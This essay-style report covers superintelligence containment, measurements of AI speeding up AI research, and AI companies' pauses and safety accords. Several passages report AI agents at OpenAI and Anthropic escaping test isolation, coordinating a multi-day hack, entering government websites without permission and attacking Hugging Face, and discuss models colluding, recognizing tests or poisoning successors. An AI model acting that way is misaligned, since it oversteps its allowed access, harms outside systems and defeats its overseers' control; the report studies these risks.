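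*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, stresses the difference between arbitrary programs and particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. The paper notes that engineers have likewise formally verified an operating system, and that they can write programs to be easier to verify.

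Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They assumed that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input, so the methods engineers use to verify systems such as train scheduling would not work on it. CSER answered that designers could build a very capable system that did not run arbitrary programs. They could, but AI companies are instead building coding agents, which are valuable because they write and run new programs.

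Particular cases can be hard to decide. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in the first version of their proof, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, compared finding harmful programs to finding "busy beavers", the simple programs that write the most symbols before they stop. For programs with five internal states, the record holder, found in 1989, stops after 47,176,870 steps. When the paper appeared, nobody could prove that about 40 other programs would never stop. An online collaboration settled the question in 2024 and confirmed the record. People can therefore answer particular questions even when no general method exists, but this one took 35 years for programs that are tiny compared with an AI model.

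Developers could make verification easier by designing systems with it in mind. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can check arbitrary AI systems, but show that developers could build an unlimited number of provably safe systems from components they had already proved safe. An ordinary neural network is also easier to check in principle than an arbitrary program, because it performs a fixed number of operations for each input and then stops, so a developer could test it on every possible input. In practice, even a 300-bit input has about 10^90 possible values, far too many to test.

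Melo and colleagues suggest checking each output as the network produces it and replacing any unacceptable output with a harmless one. This requires a program that can recognize an unacceptable output, and they admit that defining "unacceptable" is the main difficulty. A program can easily check that a probability lies between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to write a similar test for the design of a new AI model.

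The proof therefore has little bearing on whether containment can be good enough. Alfonseca and colleagues say that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small but never zero, and people accept such risks from every other technology. In the 2016 version they noted that people run billions of programs every day without formal guarantees and are confident that none will start a nuclear war. They doubted that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but computability theory cannot determine whether it would be.

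### What isolation costs in a race

A developer that holds back everything it cannot verify will hold back many harmless systems, and each delay helps its rivals. Tighter isolation also makes a system less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a proposal by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to let a confined AI answer only yes or no. Ten such answers can pick one option out of 1,024, which might be enough to choose among candidate drugs, but writing a page of software this way would take thousands of questions.

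Isolating a system could use up a developer's lead. Suppose a developer is three months ahead and isolation slows its research by a quarter. If its rival does not isolate its own system, the lead disappears after 12 months, or after six if isolation halves the pace. The leader can still reach a goal first, but only if that goal is less than nine months away at its normal pace in the first case, or three months in the second. These results hold even if research is accelerating, as long as isolation slows it by the same proportion throughout.

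If both developers isolated their systems equally well, neither would overtake the other. But each would gain by relaxing its own precautions, which is why Martin thinks the companies see slowing down as a prisoner's dilemma. Developers also can't sell an isolated system to customers, and they need that revenue to buy chips.

Isolating a system is harder still when it does AI research, because it has to write code, run experiments and help train new models on the company's own computers. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI already uses agents that run code to train, evaluate and secure its future models. Even if such a system never contacts anyone outside the company, it affects the world through the successor it helps to build. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors.

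Chalmers's point about information applies especially strongly here, because a successor consists of billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret, and the company may sell access to it to millions of people. Isolating one generation therefore achieves little if the developer releases the next without some independent way to check it.

A developer could instead keep every generation of the system inside a simulated world. Chalmers imagined AI systems going through many cycles of improvement there while people watched. He noted that the simulation would use computing power and so limit how far the systems could improve. This limit is a serious disadvantage in a race, but it might appeal to someone who wants a slow takeoff.

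Another option is to let out only results that people can check without trusting the system that produced them. A mathematical proof is the ideal case, because a simple program can verify each step. Isolation would be a small handicap in such fields, but a much larger one in work whose quality only becomes clear through use, as with a general-purpose AI model.

### Containing weaker systems

Vinge's argument and the bleakest part of Chalmers's both concern minds far beyond the human level. Chalmers was more hopeful about earlier systems. He expected that people could observe them, for at least an initial period, without giving them control over anything outside their containment, and he thought this was almost certainly safer than giving them bodies. A developer might need containment only until it had learned to make systems of roughly human ability trustworthy.

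Self-improvement gives developers less time to learn whether their containment is strong enough. If a system's capability doubled every month, containment that was adequate in January would have to hold a system 64 times as capable in July. The developer would have to notice when the containment was no longer adequate, and Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee. A waiting period, during which a developer may not use a new model to improve later ones, would help because the system would stay the same while people studied it. Containment might therefore work better as part of a deliberately slowed takeoff than as a substitute for one.

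If takeoff is gradual, developers can also learn from small failures. Drexler, whose early plan for confining superhuman machines Vinge had rejected, argued in 2019 that smaller failures usually come before large ones and that developers would be alert to unexpected behavior. Some evidence comes from 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) described OpenAI's agents as coordinating a hack that lasted several days. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not hidden their actions or pursued other goals. It also concluded that the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had been in place as intended.

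Anthropic's conclusion suggests that human error can make containment fail long before a superhuman AI breaks it. This is partly encouraging, because people can correct a faulty setup, and Anthropic says it has since tightened its test environments. But competition gives developers less time to get the setup right, and Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that misbehavior this serious was possible. Developers can learn from small failures only about the weaknesses those failures reveal, and a system that behaved well because it recognized a test would produce no small failures to learn from.

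### Services instead of one isolated agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) predicted that competitive AI capabilities "will not be boxed", because the ability to do AI research would spread too widely. But he also thought developers could get the benefits of superintelligence without building the kind of agent that would need to be contained.

Drexler described advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a limited task. A translation system, for example, takes a text and returns a translation. It might know more history and chemistry than any person, but it would have no reason to make plans for the future. Developing AI can also be a set of services. One system might suggest designs, another might test them and a third might monitor the finished products, while people chose the goals. AI would still improve AI, but no system would rewrite itself, and developers could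 test each new product before releasing it. In his view, a single agent that did all of this would offer "no compelling value" over the collection.

This arrangement could make it harder for a flawed system to corrupt its successor, because other systems would check its work. This only works if the systems don't collude against their developers. Drexler thought developers could easily prevent collusion, but OpenAI's agents coordinated even though the company had meant them to work in isolation. Anthropic's findings give him partial support. Its models had no aims beyond the exercise, as he would expect of systems built for limited tasks, but they still caused harm, so limiting a system's task does not limit what it will do to complete it.

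Companies may also choose not to build AI this way. Customers like to hand over whole jobs, and companies already sell general-purpose agents that work for hours without supervision. Dividing a job between specialized systems, with checks in between, takes extra engineering. Drexler argues in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, that people can steer superintelligent capabilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that have their own agendas. But he concedes in *AI Prospects* that competition limits what anyone can choose in the near term. Companies will adopt specialized services regardless of safety if they are also cheaper and more reliable, but if the services are slower, competition will discourage their use, as it does with any safety measure that reduces performance.

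Even if Drexler is right, his proposal would not slow the takeoff. He considers automated research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and he argues that people could guide and monitor it from outside the main research loop without slowing it. Developers might then have no dangerous agent to isolate, but new capabilities would reach the world as fast as many competing organizations could produce them. Slowing that pace would require those organizations to agree to it, or a government to force them.

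## Measurements of how far AI already speeds up AI research

The case against a slow takeoff assumes that AI speeds up AI research. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR staff study its research for eleven weeks in 2026. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

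METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

The part of the analysis that METR could publish uses AECI, a score that Anthropic adapted from the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's best score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

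The ratio depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise ordinary progress. He argues that scores for unreleased models rule this out, and reports that including them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Other ways of analyzing the scores gave METR figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 may reflect understated earlier scores for Anthropic, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. METR's overall judgment of about two also draws on evidence it could not publish, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

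Much of that unpublished evidence concerns algorithmic progress and bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Competition therefore keeps rivals and governments from seeing the evidence they would need to judge how fast a takeoff is going. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal, and that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

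### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calculate that if METR's guess is right, AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate.

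Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this gives AI too much credit. Researchers who become more productive can make use of more experiments, so their company has a strong incentive to give them more compute. In his model, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling labor alone raises it by only 46 percent. He estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, assuming that Anthropic increased research compute in proportion to the help its researchers got from AI.

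This estimate depends on an assumption about how Anthropic divides its compute, which outsiders do not know. METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. Even if AI deserves only half the credit for a doubling, it makes progress about 1.4 times as fast.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be speeding up researchers far more than it speeds up overall progress. Models improve through both more training compute and better software. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

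Software progress in turn requires both researchers and experiments. If these matter equally and only the researchers speed up, software progress grows with the square root of their speed, so they have to work nine times as fast to triple it. Cotra estimates that they would have to work four to nine times as fast. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

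Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold. This matches Cotra's estimate but only weakly confirms it, because people are bad at judging their own speed. Her estimate would also be lower if Anthropic gave its researchers more compute for experiments, as Tadepalli supposes.

### Anthropic's indicators and its threshold

By May 2026, AI was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this increase that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

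A better indicator is the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose at Anthropic from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. If it kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would reach 100 percent around November 2027. If it followed an S-shaped curve, as the spread of a new technology often does, it could reach 95 percent by about February 2027. It could also level off once only the hardest work was left. Two figures five months apart are not enough to tell which of these will happen.

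Google says AI helps with almost all its work on code, technical design and research ideas, though to varying degrees. This suggests that Anthropic's practice is not unusual, but it doesn't show how much faster other companies have become.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause.

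In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one indicator in the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

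In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Anthropic did not base this on observations of current models, so the announcement adds little to METR's evidence.

The company had conflicting incentives, because rapid progress appeals to investors but crossing a safety threshold invites scrutiny. Its public statement in August was more cautious about the speed-up than its private analysis, the opposite of what one would expect if it were exaggerating for investors. The data are too imprecise to show whether the threshold was crossed in July, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

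### Trials with people

In a 2025 METR trial, developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they used AI, yet they felt faster (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). This result is out of date, though people still cite it as evidence that AI does not help programmers. By February 2026, METR (2026) had found that newer models do speed developers up, but also that its trial method had become unreliable, because it needs people who will do some of their work without AI, and they are harder to find once most developers depend on it.

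The 2025 trial is still a good reason to distrust what people say about their own productivity. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing (METR, 2026). METR also runs its own surveys, and in an account of one about AI use, it called surveys flawed but useful because they are cheap and can address questions that are otherwise very hard to study (METR, 2026).

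METR has since tried comparing people who use different AI models, so that nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

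This figure measures the improvement from one model to the next, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. But it comes from a small trial of one task, on which progress is easier to measure than in most research.

### Tests of AI working alone

AI has more trouble with research tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

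But AI has sometimes done better than experts. Chan and colleagues cite cases in which AI systems working alone found better solutions than experts to an AI safety research problem, and predicted more accurately which research ideas would succeed. Another system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. According to a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, companies have stronger unreleased models and run them with far more compute than the public can use.

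AI has improved fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR measures this progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a five-hour horizon does not necessarily work for five hours itself, and it may fail at much shorter tasks of another kind.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization, and they are also improving at work that is harder to score.

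### Why the results differ

Fable 5 nearly halved the time people needed in METR's pilot, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. These results are compatible because in the pilot, people had already chosen the goal and could measure every improvement, whereas a model designing an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring. A company can still benefit from a system that is bad at this if its researchers are good at it. Faster coding can greatly shorten a project even if the system contributes no original ideas.

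But this explanation is harder to accept if Cotra is right that researchers work ten times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up could then have taken at most a tenth of their time before AI. Choosing experiments and interpreting results probably took more than that, so either AI is helping with them too or Cotra's figure is too high. The figure would be too high if extra compute explains part of the acceleration, or if AECI overstates progress. AECI may overstate it because it measures well-specified tasks, which companies can most easily train their models on.

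Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found evidence of such a bias in its own study of whether AI capabilities have accelerated. Progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. In these subjects, computers can check answers, so developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on huge numbers of problems. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that models take without external tools, but it had too little earlier data to rule one out.

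The argument's first premise, that AI is speeding up its own development, therefore holds at least at Anthropic. The speed-up from AI alone is probably less than twofold, and the evidence for it is strongest for work with clear goals. If the speed-up stayed constant, a takeoff that would have lasted ten years might last six or seven, which is nothing like an intelligence explosion.

An explosion would require the speed-up to keep growing. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

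### Forecasts of automated AI research

METR's assessment surprised many forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Lifland and colleagues had published forecasts less than three months before the assessment, and even the most aggressive gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November.

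They then revised their forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher". AI reaches this point when a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50 percent chance that this would happen before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably happen in 2027, unless somebody substantially slows development. They used several methods:

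| Method | When AI reaches this point |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much research work Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keeping only the runs of the group's own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

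Most of these results depend on a few figures from Anthropic, so they are less independent than they look. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's assessment influenced them more than any other source, so if METR is wrong, most of their forecasts are probably wrong in the same direction. They also could not determine with any confidence why their model had failed to predict the acceleration. The failure could mean that progress is faster than the model allows, or that the model is unreliable in other ways, including its predictions of what happens after a sudden acceleration.

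Chan and colleagues are somewhat more cautious, citing tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, much sooner than most outside researchers had projected. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

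The last two forecasts depend on what comes after automated AI research. AI could take over research at a software company years before it outperforms leading lawyers and doctors, particularly if it improves faster at work that computers can check. But if the automated researchers quickly learned to build AI that is good at everything else, the two dates would be close together.

METR's estimate was well above what Greenblatt and Lifland's group had expected, which is evidence for earlier dates. Mowshowitz was less surprised, and points out that Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the technical document it published with its Opus 5.5 model about six weeks earlier.

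The size of these errors depends on when you check and what you measure. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too low. But in November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original forecast, although METR had by then switched to harder tasks.

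These errors concern things that are fairly easy to score, such as benchmarks and time horizons. They are a good reason to expect rapid progress on well-specified tasks, but weaker evidence about when AI will be able to choose its own research problems, because nobody has measured that ability for long enough.

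## How AI companies have behaved under competition

Game-theory models predict a race when moving faster brings large rewards and nobody can restrain rivals. The leading AI companies now face the choice of whether to race, with a great deal of money at stake. They have weakened some promises because of their competitors, but they have also delayed some models without any agreement that others would do the same.

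### What speed pays

Anthropic's rewards are the easiest to measure because it published its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. In the table below, the half-year revenues come from *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), the third-quarter revenue and compute commitments from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and the share sale proceeds from *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

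| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2025 | 1.2 |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | 16.3 |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 16.8 |
| Proceeds of the share sale | 81 |
| Commitments to pay for compute | about 800 |

Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand even before the share sale, so a shortage of cash does not explain its hurry. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, and $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss for that period was an accounting charge. Its compute commitments are a stronger source of pressure. They equal about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic can meet them comfortably only if it keeps growing fast.

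The third quarter also suggests how quickly a company suffers when it falls behind. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in those three months, but the half-year figures imply that it had grown about two and a half times in the previous three. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to how Anthropic's models compared with its rivals', since customers disliked several of its releases but were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Others blame a seasonal dip, and one quarter is too little evidence to tell who is right. Still, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for users, so many of its customers can probably switch easily.

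Investors also reward companies for automating AI research. Mowshowitz interprets the share-sale filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company also warns in the filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors still bought the shares, in the largest initial offering on record.

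Other companies face similar incentives. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which has an AI business, went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. In September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Martin cites a projection that AI capital spending could reach 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027. If spending reaches that level, a slowdown would hurt builders, chipmakers and lenders as well as AI companies, giving them all reason to oppose it.

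Martin also reports that AI shares fell in the week after several chief executives called for a slowdown in September, and he sees the drop as a strong incentive not to act on such calls. But when Anthropic announced on November 30 that it was delaying its next model, its own shares rose 15.9 percent. The September calls raised the prospect that the whole industry would slow down and buy less equipment, whereas in November one company postponed one training run. The rise may also have had other causes, particularly since Anthropic had first listed its shares less than two weeks earlier. Still, it makes it hard to argue that the stock market would not have tolerated a six-week delay.

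### Promises that depend on rivals

Frontier developers publish safety policies that describe which capabilities would be dangerous and which safeguards those capabilities would require. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these policies typically include conditions for halting development if a dangerous capability emerges before the safeguards are ready. The commitment to halt doesn't slow a company until those conditions are met. Halting then may let competitors overtake the company, so the commitment is a good test of how competition affects companies' intentions to develop AI safely.

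In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its policy, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

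This reasoning works better for some dangers than for others. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI protects people less by refusing them the same help. But if the danger is that developers lose control of their systems, a second poorly guarded system adds to the risk of an accident. The exception also lets one careless company lower the standard at another. If several companies had the same exception, the least careful one would influence the safeguards of all the others, although the requirement to stay more protective would limit how far those safeguards fell.

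In 2023, Anthropic published a policy that committed it to pause training more powerful models whenever it could not meet its own safety standards for them. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. The new version requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment only while it is ahead of its competitors, and the delay can end sooner if it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

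A promise of this kind requires a company to wait only while it is ahead, when waiting does it the least harm. Amodei himself says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the policy could require a delay of a few months at most, and none from a company in second place.

People disagree about why Anthropic made this change. A cynic would say that it withdrew a burdensome promise as the time to keep it approached. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would change who leads without making the world more careful. These explanations imply very different things about the company's character, but in both, the reason is competition from rivals. The change is therefore good evidence for the premise that companies will not bind themselves while their competitors remain free, but weaker evidence that they would refuse to slow down under a rule that applied to everyone.

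### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which has 1,386 signatories. It warns that automated AI research could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems it produces, and that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

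The signatories who direct the research include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief science officer of Anthropic and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, also signed. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that going slower would give people much-needed time but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

Signing the statement committed nobody to slow down, and because chief executives also signed, most employees probably put their careers at little risk. The statement's main value lies in what rivals learned about each other. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. That knowledge could be enough to produce restraint if the companies are in a stag hunt, but not if they are in a prisoner's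 dilemma. Schulman also wanted the companies to start working out how to coordinate before the government became involved.

In early September, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). That weekend Amodei published his first essay on pacing. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours, according to Martin.

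Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

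He also said he had not supported earlier calls for a pause because nobody could have made good use of the extra time in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models are much more informative, so he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This argument is reasonable for alignment research but applies less to laws and inspection, which governments could have been preparing since 2023 without a powerful model to study.

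His plan had three steps, and Anthropic promised to take only the first without waiting for others. In that step, the company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could report incidents and check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Regulators sometimes work alongside bank staff in a similar way. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Governments would help, because some forms of coordination raise legal difficulties. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments.

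The step that Anthropic took alone, hosting evaluators, was the one that slowed it down least. Evaluators take up staff time and may find something embarrassing, but a company can host them and still train its next model on schedule. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would allow developers to work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes his proposal easier for companies to accept, so their acceptance in September is weak evidence of what they would sacrifice.

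Even so, outside evaluators could make later sacrifices more likely. A company that fears a rival will cheat might trust an evaluator who works in the rival's offices. Anthropic had started to work with such embedded evaluators by the end of November. But evaluators' usefulness depends on what they are allowed to tell others, and Anthropic had METR's most informative evidence about the company's acceleration redacted.

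The companies made a joint promise on September 29. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, joined President Donald Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the accord asks each company to set up:

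- controls on the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, including measures to stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the other three

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models or how much of its research it may hand to AI, so a company could comply and still race. The accord also creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

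Some of these controls might still slow a company down, because an auditor or board committee that finds a serious problem could insist on a delay. And since all six companies signed, none falls behind the other five by paying for the controls. An agreement among rivals needs to achieve roughly this, but each company has to trust the others to be thorough. Amodei called the accord "a start". Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as evidence that the companies were already taking responsibility for safety, which suggests that the administration did not see it as a first step toward a law.

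### Delays at OpenAI

A company gives up more by delaying a model than by signing a statement. OpenAI announced several delays in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated test environment. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company was also slowing the release of new models.

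In late September, OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. It said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to its head of safety systems, the model had become more persistent but had not met the company's standard for avoiding unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

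Either OpenAI resumed some training between the two pauses, or the first pause did not cover all of its most advanced models. Outsiders could not easily tell which. The difference greatly affects how much the pauses slowed its progress, because a company can stop one large training run and use the same chips to improve an existing model or test ideas for the next one.

These delays also had a commercial motive. Few businesses would want an agent that breaks into government websites, and a company that released one could expect lawsuits. OpenAI may therefore have lost little by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until it behaved better. A company also loses less by delaying a launch when it cannot serve more customers, and in September so many people were using Astra that OpenAI ran short of compute and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

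OpenAI's slowdown was only partial. The day after it announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, it presented a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Basu also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's leaders dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models first broke into other organizations' systems. If that report is right, the company became more careful after the damage was public, when caution had fewer downsides relative to carelessness than before.

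Altman also said that OpenAI would postpone its own stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Until it lists, the company won't have public shareholders who might object to delays. But waiting can't have cost it much if private investors were willing to supply $30 billion in the meantime.

### Delays at Anthropic

Amodei announced Anthropic's largest measures on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. If that is true, Anthropic had a weaker commercial motive than OpenAI did in September, and its delay is better evidence that a company was willing to give something up.

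Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. A six-week delay to all of a company's work would halve a three-month lead, but Anthropic's delay holds back only one stage of one model. Its researchers can still improve existing models and prepare for the next one, so Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

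The cost in revenue is harder to estimate. If the delay set Anthropic's whole business back six weeks, and revenue kept growing 45 percent a quarter, revenue on any given date would be about 16 percent lower than without the delay. At the third-quarter revenue rate, that is about $2.6 billion every three months. This is close to a worst case, because Anthropic would keep selling its existing models. If the new model would instead have added 10 percent to revenue for those six weeks, the delay would cost less than $800 million, or about 1 percent of what the company had just raised from investors.

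Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. The company calls this an experiment. It can still use its older models for the same research, so it gives up only the new model's advantage over them. If the new model makes research 20 percent faster, waiting two weeks to use it sets research back by a little over two days. The wait would set research back further if each model were a much bigger improvement on the last, which is also when the time would be most useful.

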